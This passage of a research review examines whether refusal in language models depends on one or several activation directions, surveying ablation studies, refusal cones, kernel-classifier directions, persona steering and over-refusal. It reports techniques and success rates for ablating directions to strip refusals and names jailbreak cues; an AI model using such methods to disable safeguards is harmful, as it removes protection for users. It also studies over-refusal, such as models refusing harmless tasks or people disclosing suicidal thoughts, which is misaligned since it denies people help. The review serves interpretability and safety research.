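This holds only at the layer where the ablation happens. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (1, 2). If we ablate the first axis before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer adds 0, so the second number stays at 1 instead of becoming 2.

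Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. They ablated each direction in turn on 128 harmful prompts, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer:

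$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu\big)$$

Adding this condition to the search produced several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the last, but all were clearly more effective than random directions.

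They then ablated these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The harmful-answer rate rose with each added direction, and at four it first exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain, so the improvement didn't come simply from removing more directions.

This is good evidence that several directions contribute to refusal in that model, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that they correspond to distinct mechanisms. Directions that are independent in this sense don't influence each other, but they could still contribute to a single decision. In the toy model, removing the first number doesn't change the second, yet both feed into the same sum. It also took four of the directions to beat a single difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimized all the directions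 toward the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Directions from a kernel classifier

The search for cones is slow, especially for reasoning models. Winninger proposed a much faster method that starts by training a classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is a kernel classifier, which scores a new activation by how similar it is to each training example:

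$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

Unlike a linear probe, it can learn a curved boundary. At each training activation, the gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction that would change the score fastest. Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives a matrix,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

whose leading eigenvectors are the candidate directions. For a linear classifier, all the gradients are parallel and $M$ has rank 1. For a curved boundary, the gradients point different ways and the rank is higher. The method then uses $M$ to redefine similarity, retrains the classifier and repeats.

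PCA finds directions along which activations vary, while this method finds directions along which the classifier's score varies. That removes one source of irrelevant components. But a direction can help the classifier predict whether a prompt is harmful without influencing the model's refusals.

Winninger used 720 matched pairs of prompts in four languages and tested four Qwen 3 reasoning models and one older model. The table shows the rates of harmful answers. The method removes later directions only partly, in proportion to their eigenvalues, so the last two columns show the effect of a milder intervention than full ablation.

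| Model | Unaltered | Difference in means | 1 kernel direction | 3 kernel directions | 5 kernel directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8B and 14B models. In the 1.7B model, it raised the harmful-answer rate from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect of removing safety directions from that model probably comes from general disruption.

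The kernel directions also beat Winninger's version of the cone search, which reached only 34% on Qwen 3 8B with five directions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cone search used different prompts, with the models' reasoning switched off. The kernel directions also came from a pool of prompts that included HarmBench, the benchmark Winninger used for testing.

Two further tests suggest that the kernel directions differ greatly in their effects. Leaving out the first direction made the ablation much less effective. Adding it to Qwen 3 8B's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. The second direction caused refusals for only some requests before the text turned to nonsense. The third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth had none at all. Winninger could not tell whether this reflects a mistake in the implementation or a misunderstanding of the subspace.

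The 14B result is the hardest to interpret because ablation lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, for reasons Winninger could not explain. A damaged model may give fewer harmful answers without refusing more often, so a rate of 19% doesn't mean that the model refused the other 81%.

Winninger considers measurement the study's main problem, partly because changing a judge's instructions can change its scores. The jump from 20% to 62% on the 8B model is too large to attribute to ordinary disagreement between judges, but smaller differences between methods may not mean much.

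### Do larger models need more directions?

Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that their cones remained more effective in larger Qwen 2.5 models. They suggest that this is because larger models have longer activation vectors, which leave more room for perpendicular directions.

Results from other model families don't follow this pattern. In the original single-direction study, ablating one direction worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. A forum experiment with small models found nearly the opposite trend within the Llama family. Its author removed one difference-in-means direction from each of seven models and had a language model score how far the replies complied with harmful requests. Compliance was about 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, but 21% for Llama-3.2-1B and 15% for Llama-3.2-3B.

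The author then combined the best directions from several layers and repeated the test on 500 prompts.

| Directions removed | 1B model: compliance | 1B model: coherence | 3B model: compliance | 3B model: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 95% | 26% | 98% |
| 3 | 37% | 94% | 34% | 96% |
| 5 | 30% | 92% | 37% | 95% |

The author reads this as a sign that refusal in these models occupies a low-rank subspace. Since most of the refusal survived, the experiment doesn't show that this is the right subspace. Removing the directions from all 15 layers the author tried in the 1B model raised compliance to only 33% and lowered coherence to 82%.

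Size may therefore matter less than how a model was trained. In the Qwen 3 models, the point at which the directions are extracted may also matter. Winninger extracted them at the end of the prompt, but these models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, so a direction measured before the reasoning may not reliably predict how the model answers after it.

### Several directions, or one poor estimate?

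If refusal falls slowly as researchers remove more directions, it may depend on several directions, or it may depend mainly on one that they have estimated badly. In the second case, removing each extra direction eliminates more of what the first estimate missed.

The second explanation can produce a convincing curve. Suppose the model uses only one direction, $t$. A researcher has $k$ estimates of it, each with cosine $c$ to $t$, and their errors are perpendicular to $t$ and to each other. Ablating the subspace they span leaves this share of the component along $t$:

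$$\frac{1 - c^2}{k c^2 + 1 - c^2}$$

For $c = 0.55$, the share is 70% with one estimate, 43% with three and 32% with five. Refusal would fall steadily as the researcher removed more directions, even though only one direction matters.

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) report results relevant to both explanations. They divided the activations of harmful prompts into 16 neighboring regions and subtracted the harmless average from the center of each to get 16 directions. They then searched for the combinations of two to seven directions that produced the most harmful answers. The table compares these combinations with the difference in means and with one direction from Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search, on 159 HarmBench prompts.

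| Model | Difference in means | One optimized direction | Two directions | Best result with two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 1% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15% | 32% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen 14B | 75% | 46% | 75% | 92% |

On Gemma, one optimized direction did almost as well as the best combination, so the difference in means was a poor estimate. On Llama-3, two directions did far better than either one alone, but this may not mean that several dimensions are needed. A better single direction probably exists, because Arditi and colleagues' single direction left only 15% of the same model's replies safe on a different benchmark. Llama-2 is the strongest evidence for several dimensions, since its rate kept climbing up to seven directions.

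The comparison also gives the combinations an advantage, because Piras and colleagues chose them after up to 512 trials on validation prompts and did no comparable search for the difference in means. Many of the 16 directions were also closely aligned with each other and with the difference in means. This could mean that refusal has several related facets, as Piras and colleagues suggest, or that the directions are repeated estimates of a single one. Removing seven directions from Llama-2 also shrank the average spread of harmful prompts around their center from 5.85 to 1.25, so the ablation removed much more than the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

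For Qwen3-8B, there is direct evidence that the usual estimate, the plain difference in means, is poor. Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) report in *WRDO* that removing it gave a harmful-answer rate of 22%, while removing one better-weighted direction at each layer gave 95%. The latter is also higher than the 73% Winninger reported with five kernel directions, although the two studies used different judges. In a separate comparison on three models, the better-weighted direction and a refusal cone gave results within nine points of each other. Because the direction can differ from layer to layer, these results don't prove that one fixed direction would be enough for the whole network.

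The choice of prompts can also make one direction look inadequate. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* tested 11 separate directions and one built from all the groups of prompts together. Ablating the combined direction suppressed refusal broadly.

However, the extra directions don't seem to be just sampling noise. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-dimensional subspace to each of several categories of refusal, and the subspaces changed little when they resampled the prompts. But a confound such as topic would also be stable under resampling, so this doesn't show that the model uses both dimensions to refuse. Sharma and colleagues stopped at two dimensions because higher ranks caused more side effects on other behaviors.

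Poor estimation explains much of the apparent need for extra directions in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, but it doesn't easily explain why the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B added to each other's effects. Several dimensions may still be needed in that model and in Llama-2.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

The most direct test would search a subspace whose ablation stops refusal for the best single direction. Researchers would choose that direction on one set of prompts and test it on another, measuring harmful answers, coherence and performance on unrelated tasks. If ablating it worked as well as ablating the whole subspace, the extra directions were only correcting for error in the original estimate of that direction. If it worked much less well after an equally thorough search, refusal would depend on more than one direction.

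Ablation alone can't show how many directions refusal depends on, because removing extra directions may also disrupt the model. A second test would swap activation components between matched harmful and harmless prompts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a method that learns a subspace and its size together, by checking whether swapping the component within it changes the output as predicted. If refusal depends on one direction, the learned subspace should shrink to one dimension. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) adds two useful controls, swapping the components in random subspaces of the same size and swapping everything outside the learned subspace. If the second control also changed whether the model refused, the learned subspace would be missing part of what affects refusal.

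Researchers could also vary the number of prompts. Random error shrinks as the sample grows, so if the extra directions only compensate for that error, the number that must be removed should fall toward one. Researchers could also split the prompts into two parts, extract a subspace from each, and see which directions appear in both. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (2026), a statistical analysis of this approach, shows that the two subspaces agree best when the parts are equal in size. For refusal, the parts should come from collections with different topics and phrasing, because a confound present in both would otherwise be mistaken for a refusal direction.

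## What do the separate directions represent?

To refuse a request, a model has to detect a problem with it, select refusal over answering, and generate the refusal text. Researchers have extracted directions that seem to match each of these steps, and others that match particular kinds of harm, refusal or prompt. Directions with low cosine similarity are easy to find, but it is harder to show that they have different functions.

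### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the chat template. When they added the harmfulness direction to the activations on harmless requests, models treated the requests as harmful. Adding the refusal direction instead made models refuse, but usually didn't change their judgment of whether the request was harmful.

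Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This fits the earlier finding that probes still detect harm in models that no longer refuse. However, the apparent harmfulness signal at the end of the request may partly reflect vocabulary, since a word-based classifier outperformed one of Mishra and colleagues' probes there.

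If recognizing harm leads to refusal, removing a harm direction should make refusal less common. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. At each layer, they fitted an LDA direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. They then ablated the direction one layer at a time on 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse. The main test used the layer where the projection onto the harm direction grows fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18.

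| Layer ablated | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal rate | OLMo2-7B, refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer of fastest growth | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

A drop of about 34 points from a single layer is large. The effects at layers 4 and 30 are much smaller, so general damage from ablation is a less likely explanation. But the table has no results for ablating a random direction at the middle layer, and that layer might be more sensitive to any disturbance. The judge was Llama Guard 3, so the refusal rates may include evasive answers.

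More seriously, this harm direction may partly be a refusal direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt read the activations at the last token before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is encoded. Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer safe ones, so a direction fitted to that contrast at that position would pick up both harmfulness and refusal. Separating the two would require harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

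### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. They may be unable to do what the user asks, or the request may be missing something. The 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* come from these categories:

- six that concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice
- two that concern the model's limits, including questions that treat it as a human
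- two that concern incomplete or indeterminate requests
- one that concerns over-refusal

In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions from repeated samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling error can't explain the differences between categories. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for incomplete requests or missing capabilities.

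The researchers then added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful prompts, which they should refuse, and 100 benign ones. They chose the prompts so that each unaltered model refused exactly 50% of each group. The table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then on benign ones.

| Direction added | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 94%, 97% |
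| Treating the model as human | 100%, 97% | 88%, 85% | 96%, 100% |
| Indeterminate requests | 96%, 93% | 97%, 93% | 97%, 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |

The paper concludes that all the directions act as one control, each trading refusal against over-refusal in nearly the same way. These refusal and over-refusal rates are weak evidence for that, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses almost everything. The researchers also tried weaker settings, where they describe the two rates as rising in parallel.

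The direction for incomplete requests is an exception. On Qwen it left both rates close to 50%, so it had no clear overall effect. In a separate test on 25 harmful prompts that Qwen normally refuses, 60% of the replies under this direction were not refusals.

The directions differed more in the wording they produced. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that an AI is not capable of stealing under one direction, and that it did not understand under another. A language model judge sorted the refusals by the reason given. In Gemma, the direction found from questions that treat the model as human always produced refusals about the model's own limits. With the direction found from the same questions, 48% of Llama's refusals and 64% of Qwen's were ordinary safety refusals. Models would be expected to give safety refusals to harmful prompts anyway, so the evidence that the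 direction sets the style of refusal is good for Gemma and mixed for the other two.

### One shared component can explain the ablations

The ablation results look contradictory at first. The table shows how many normally refused prompts a model stopped refusing when the researchers removed one direction.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
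| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| One direction from all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The last row also removes only one direction, extracted from a mixture of prompts from every category. A simple model shows why it could work so much better. Let $g$ be a unit direction that drives refusal, and let each category $i$ add its own unit direction $q_i$, at right angles to $g$ and to the others. Measured from the harmless average, a prompt in category $i$ has the activation

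$$x_i = g + q_i.$$

The cosine between any two categories' directions is then 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding any of them increases the component along $g$ by the same amount, so all of them cause refusal equally well. Ablating category $i$'s direction removes the whole of $g$ from its own prompts but only half of it from the prompts of other categories:

$$x_j - \frac{(g+q_i)\cdot x_j}{2}(g+q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}g + q_j - \tfrac{1}{2}q_i.$$

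Ablating the average of all 11 directions removes $g$ completely from prompts in every category. A single refusal component combined with category-specific features would therefore produce distinct directions with similar steering effects. Ablating one of these directions would transfer poorly to other categories unless the direction came from a mixture.

The model doesn't explain every result in the table, such as the 73.5% for over-refusal in Qwen. Despite its label, the over-refusal direction may be a good estimate of harmfulness. According to the paper's appendix, it comes from contrasting the unsafe prompts in XSTest with their safe lookalikes, which would cancel out much of the difference in topic.

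The paper's text is also hard to reconcile with its table. The text says that removing the general safety direction makes refusals collapse on the safety categories and leaves refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the others. That should have changed far more than the 2% to 14% of replies reported in the table. The text and table may describe different test sets, but until that is clear, the effect of removing one category's direction is uncertain.

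More direct evidence for a shared component comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is either active or inactive on a given prompt. The researchers scored latent $j$ by how much more often it was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones:

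$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

A small group of latents scored highly in all 11 categories, and a larger group scored highly in only one or a few. When the researchers rebuilt each prompt's activation from its category's top latents alone, the result had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the category's refusal direction. Adding the average direction of ten top latents made the models refuse more, while random latents had much weaker effects.

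The overlap may be somewhat inflated because ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts. A latent that is rarely active on that pool would tend to score well in all ten. Steering with latents worked less uniformly than the paper's summary implies. When steered with the latents for crime, Llama refused 98% of the benign prompts but only 59% of the harmful ones.

### Does over-refusal have its own directions?

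If over-refusal had its own direction, developers could remove it without affecting the refusal of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for such a direction in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to perform ordinary tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on text that was sometimes alarming. Refusing to label the sentiment of a sentence about killing counts as over-refusal, since the task is harmless.

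They computed two differences in means with the same baseline:

$$r_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}^{\text{harmful, refused}} - \bar{h}^{\text{benign, answered}}, \qquad r_{\text{over}} = \bar{h}^{\text{benign, refused}} - \bar{h}^{\text{benign, answered}}$$

Ablating $r_{\text{harm}}$ cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and caused no refusals of ordinary requests. In a separate comparison, it cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. A method that adjusts activations differently for each task eliminated over-refusals but also cut refusals of harmful requests to 30%, so both interventions reduced both kinds of refusal.

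The cosine between the two directions was only 0.41 at layer 17, but the model may still have a single way of refusing. The first contrast compares harmful requests with benign ones, so it contains both harmfulness and refusal. The second uses only benign requests, so it should contain refusal with much less harmfulness. That difference could lower the cosine even if the two directions share a refusal component.

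Maskey and colleagues also argue that over-refusal differs from task to task. At layer 12, activations clustered clearly by task, and over-refused prompts lay inside their task's cluster instead of near the refused harmful requests. To compare the directions across tasks, the researchers measured how much a single best direction could capture of each set of directions.

| Model | Harmful-request refusal | Over-refusal |
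|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The contrast is large on Llama and small on the other two models. On Gemma, the directions for harmful requests and over-refusal were also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge this and consider their conclusion about over-refusal established only for Llama.

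Even there, part of the variation could be noise. In the larger dataset behind this table, six tasks had more than ten over-refusals, and five of those had only 11 to 18. Suppose that the six tasks share one true direction, and that each estimate has cosine $c$ to it, with independent errors. The best single direction then captures a share of

$$\frac{1 + 5c^2}{6}.$$

This equals 46.9% when $c = 0.60$. Such poor estimates are plausible with so few examples, especially because the over-refusal differences were short. The same amount of error rotates a short vector more than a long one. Extracting each task's direction twice, from separate sets of prompts, would show how much of the variation is real.

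### A dominant component and its inputs

Directions can also represent cues that a model detects before making a decision. Pan and colleagues found such cues in the changes that safety training made to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on jailbreaks and harmless requests. The largest component of the resulting change predicted refusal well in the later layers.

To interpret the smaller components, they traced each one back to the words that activated it. They took the size of the activation's projection onto a component and divided it among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer back to the input tokens, keeping the total constant. The same method measures how much a component at one layer contributes to a component at a later one. The table shows components at layer 14, numbered by size, for an example prompt that combines several jailbreak techniques.

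| Component | Words that activate it most | Contribution to the largest component at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5 | the pieces of "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The first component responds to the harmful subject. The second responds to a hypothetical framing and makes refusal less likely. The fifth makes refusal more likely and probably reflects role-play jailbreaks, which often mention ChatGPT by name. The name itself is harmless, but it was a useful warning sign in this training data.

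Labels based on a few words from one prompt are only suggestive. The experiment on the sixth component is stronger evidence. This component is active when a prompt combines an imagined scenario with a demand for a cheerful opening, as one family of jailbreaks does. Removing it stopped the trained model from refusing those jailbreaks, but the model still refused others. Removing the largest component at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned in training.

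This is good evidence that the two directions have different roles. The sixth component seems to detect one pattern and pass the result to a refusal direction that many patterns share, so calling it a separate refusal mechanism would be misleading. The cues it detects also depend on the training data, and a model trained without these jailbreaks might not have this component.

### Why removing a harm subspace left replies safe

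*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) divides the directions more finely, by kind of harm. Each of its 55 probes was trained to separate ten prompts about one subcategory, such as employment scams or weapons, from ten Alpaca instructions. As described earlier, the probes' weight vectors lie mostly along one line.

Removing the whole subspace from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B left 94% of replies to harmful requests safe. This looks like the reverse of what Arditi and colleagues found when they ablated a refusal direction. But the unaltered model was already safe 89% of the time:

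| Removed | Llama, residual stream | Llama, attention output | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Largest direction | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Whole subspace | 94% | 91% | 94% |

The rates come from 100 prompts, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. The ablation had little or no effect, and there are several likely reasons:

- Shah and colleagues ablated only five layers, so later ones could restore the information.
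- A probe's weight vector can point away from the difference in means, so removing it may leave most of that difference in place.
- The information was still available. After removing each probe's direction, they trained new probes on what remained, and these were about 87% accurate, compared with 90% before.
- The probes may have learned something other than harm. Their average accuracy on prompts from other sources was only 60% in the residual stream and 65% in the attention output.

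Little evidence suggests that the 55 directions represent 55 kinds of harm. When the researchers grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the broader harm categories no better than chance. At one layer, the words that most activated the tax planning probe included "effective", "medicines" and "fast". Because each probe had so few prompts, most of the probes may have learned the same general contrast with Alpaca.

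The result also shows why it matters whether a harm direction represents recognizing harm or producing it. Removing a direction that helps a model recognize harmful requests should make its replies less safe, while removing one that helps it write harmful text should make them safer. Shah and colleagues hoped to make replies safer, but their ablations don't clearly show either effect.

Subtracting a multiple of the largest direction had a larger effect than ablating it. Subtraction from Llama's attention output cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak method from 94% to 50%. The same intervention on Qwen left the success rate at 100%, and subtraction in Llama's residual stream brought no consistent improvement. Without a comparison to random directions of the same length, it is hard to tell whether the improvement on Llama occurred because the direction represents harmfulness or because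 subtracting it disturbed the activations.

A single direction may still fit some kinds of harm better than others. Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the layer at which a prompt's projection onto the harm direction first became unusually high. In Llama, the average was layer 7 for jailbreaks, 11 for hate speech and 19 for social stereotypes. The projection rose from one layer to the next only 58% of the time for stereotypes, compared with 83% for jailbreaks and 49% for benign prompts. A single harm direction therefore seems to capture stereotypes poorly.

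### Replies to people in distress

Most of these studies test a direction on the same kind of prompts they extracted it from. A stricter test is whether a direction extracted from ordinary harmful requests also controls refusals of a quite different kind of prompt. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts. These people are usually looking for support, so a refusal can itself be harmful.

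Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the disclosures, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%. These figures include replies that only referred the person elsewhere. Most of the other six models almost always engaged.

Goel and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions. The direction predicted which disclosures from people in distress models would refuse, and ablating it in Phi-4-mini and Llama reduced those refusals. This suggests that the models refuse these disclosures and harmful requests through the same direction. Shared topics are an unlikely explanation, because the instructions excluded suicide and self-harm.

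The models may have refused because they misclassified the disclosures as harmful requests, or they may have distinguished them from harmful requests and refused anyway. A direction read at the end of the prompt can't easily separate these two explanations, for the same reason as in the harm-direction test.

Ablation reduced refusals but didn't make the replies better. A second judge checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information or affirming harmful beliefs. In several cases, ablation increased the share of replies with at least one fault. Giving the models a response protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and faults. The refusal direction affects whether a model engages, but a good reply also requires abilities that ablation doesn't add.

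But the generic direction doesn't control every refusal. Removing it had little effect on models told to refuse all requests, perhaps because following that instruction doesn't require detecting harm.

### Personas

A persona is the character a model presents, such as a helpful or hostile one. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, asked whether a compliant persona could override refusal. They extracted a persona direction by comparing activations when the model was told to answer fully with activations when it was told to withhold information, and added it at layer 20. On 313 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 97% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69% to 32% in Qwen2.5-7B.

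They removed the persona direction again at various layers. The table gives the results for Llama. Replies in the last column were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and were usually incoherent or off topic.

| Intervention | Refusals | Neither refused nor harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 56.2% |
| Also removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| Also removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% |
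| Also removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| Also removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 31.3% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 54.0% |

Zhong and Li interpret this as a gate in the late layers, where the persona determines whether a refusal already under way reaches the output. Two of the rows can't support that reading, because removal at layer 20 immediately follows the addition and largely undoes it, while removal at layer 18 comes too early to undo it. The result at layer 22 is more informative because it shows that most of the effect could still be reversed two layers after the addition.

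They also reject the idea that the persona direction just cancels the refusal direction, because the two are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama. But even with this small overlap, adding a large amount of the persona direction can shift the activation far along the refusal direction. The overlap is unsurprising, since some of the instructions to withhold information told the model to refuse.

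Another argument for the gate, though probably a weak one, is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusals, while adding it at later layers partly did. The classification counted 96% of Llama's replies after the early addition as harmful, but their average StrongREJECT score was 0.008 out of 1, and a separate judge found almost no harmful information in them. The early addition probably broke the text, which would make it poor evidence of where the persona acts. Zhong and Li suggest that it may cause a separate kind of failure.

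The experiment shows that pushing a model toward compliance can suppress refusal through a direction mostly distinct from the usual one, but not that refusal normally depends on persona. A better test would ablate the persona direction in an unaltered model, or in one whose prompt led it to adopt a persona.

### When do distinct directions mean distinct mechanisms?

A low cosine between two directions shows that the model represents some difference between the two sets of prompts, but not that this difference affects refusal. In the model of 11 categories above, every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, yet only $g$ influences the decision. If each category's own part were three times as long, the cosine would fall to 0.1, but refusal would work the same way.

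Conversely, directions with a high cosine can come from separate mechanisms. Two parts of a network could detect different things, such as a dangerous topic and a familiar jailbreak phrase, and write their results to the same direction. Directions measured after that point would look identical, although disabling one detector would leave the other working. Pan and colleagues' sixth component is easier to distinguish at layer 14 than its effect would be at layer 25.

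Evidence for distinct mechanisms has to come from interventions with different effects. Ablating direction A should stop behavior A and leave behavior B unchanged, and ablating direction B should do the reverse. The first result alone isn't enough, because behavior B might just be harder to stop.

By this standard, the case for separating recognition of harm from refusal is fairly good. Zhao and colleagues found that their two directions affected the models' judgments differently, though they tested this by adding the directions, which is a weaker test than ablation. In the over-refusal experiments, each intervention reduced both kinds of refusal, though in different proportions, which suggests overlapping mechanisms. A reported 30% to 50% of refusals based on missing information or ability survive removal of the safety direction, which is half of the evidence needed to show that they are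 separate. The other half would be evidence that removing a direction specific to those refusals leaves the model refusing harmful requests as often as before.

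## Where does the low rank come from, and is it particular to safety?

Safety training examples often begin their refusals with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets argues that each example therefore pushes a model's activations in nearly the same direction, so refusal becomes concentrated in that direction. If so, the low rank comes partly from repetitive wording, and more varied refusals should raise the rank. Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers.

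A low-rank subspace that affects safety may also affect other abilities. In experiments on further training, the subspaces for safety and for other abilities overlapped a lot, although ablating a refusal direction usually does little damage to other abilities.

### Why the same first word gives the same push

The model scores each possible next token $k$ by the dot product of its last activation $h$ with an output vector $w_k$, then turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If a training refusal should begin with token $r$, the loss is $-\log p_r$. The change to $h$ that lowers this loss fastest points along

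$$-\nabla_h \ell = w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k.$$

Training therefore pushes the activation toward the output vector of the desired word, $w_r$, and away from the average output vector of the words the model currently predicts. If every refusal begins with "I", then $w_r$ is the same in every example. If the model also predicts similar first words for all harmful prompts, the average is nearly constant, and every example pushes the activation in nearly the same direction.

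Labunets worked out the effect of varied openings with a matrix $E$ that has one row per refusal and one column per token. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. No row has two 1s, so the columns are at right angles, and the squared singular values are simply the number of refusals $c_k$ that begin with each token. For $N$ refusals, the stable rank (the total divided by the largest squared singular value) is

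$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\text{frequency of the most common opening}}.$$

This number is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. If half the refusals begin with "I", it is 2, no matter how varied the other openings are.

The current prediction weakens this effect. Suppose a model is already certain to begin with "I", and we train it on $m$ other openings, all equally common. Every push is then $w_r - w_{\text{I}}$. If the output vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, the stable rank of these pushes is

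$$\frac{2m}{m+1},$$

which is 1.88 for sixteen openings and never reaches 2, since all the pushes share the step away from "I".

Labunets saw a similar levelling-off when pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals that began with up to 16 different openings. The model normally began its refusals of these prompts with "I". As the number of openings grew, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose at first but soon flattened. The stable rank was about 2.3 times higher at layer 7, so the formula for $E$ predicts the trend in stable rank better than its size.

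### What happened in OLMo-2

Labunets used 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench to compare five released checkpoints of OLMo-2, each from a different stage of training. The base model seldom refused, and ablating its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. The four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. Ablation reduced refusal in all four, but the reduction was smaller right after supervised fine-tuning than at later stages. The direction barely changed after supervised fine-tuning.

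This shows that a working refusal direction appeared by the time of supervised fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that the base model had none, because a model that rarely refuses has few refusals for ablation to remove. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and fine-tuned models from several families and found that their refusal directions differed. The base model's direction transferred poorly to the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model's direction worked in the base model. So the base model may already be able to turn that direction into a refusal, and training may mainly teach it to shift its activations along the direction when a prompt is harmful.

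Du and colleagues also found that the direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning. Stock refusals can't explain that direction, so repeated openings are at most one way a concept can come to have a single direction.

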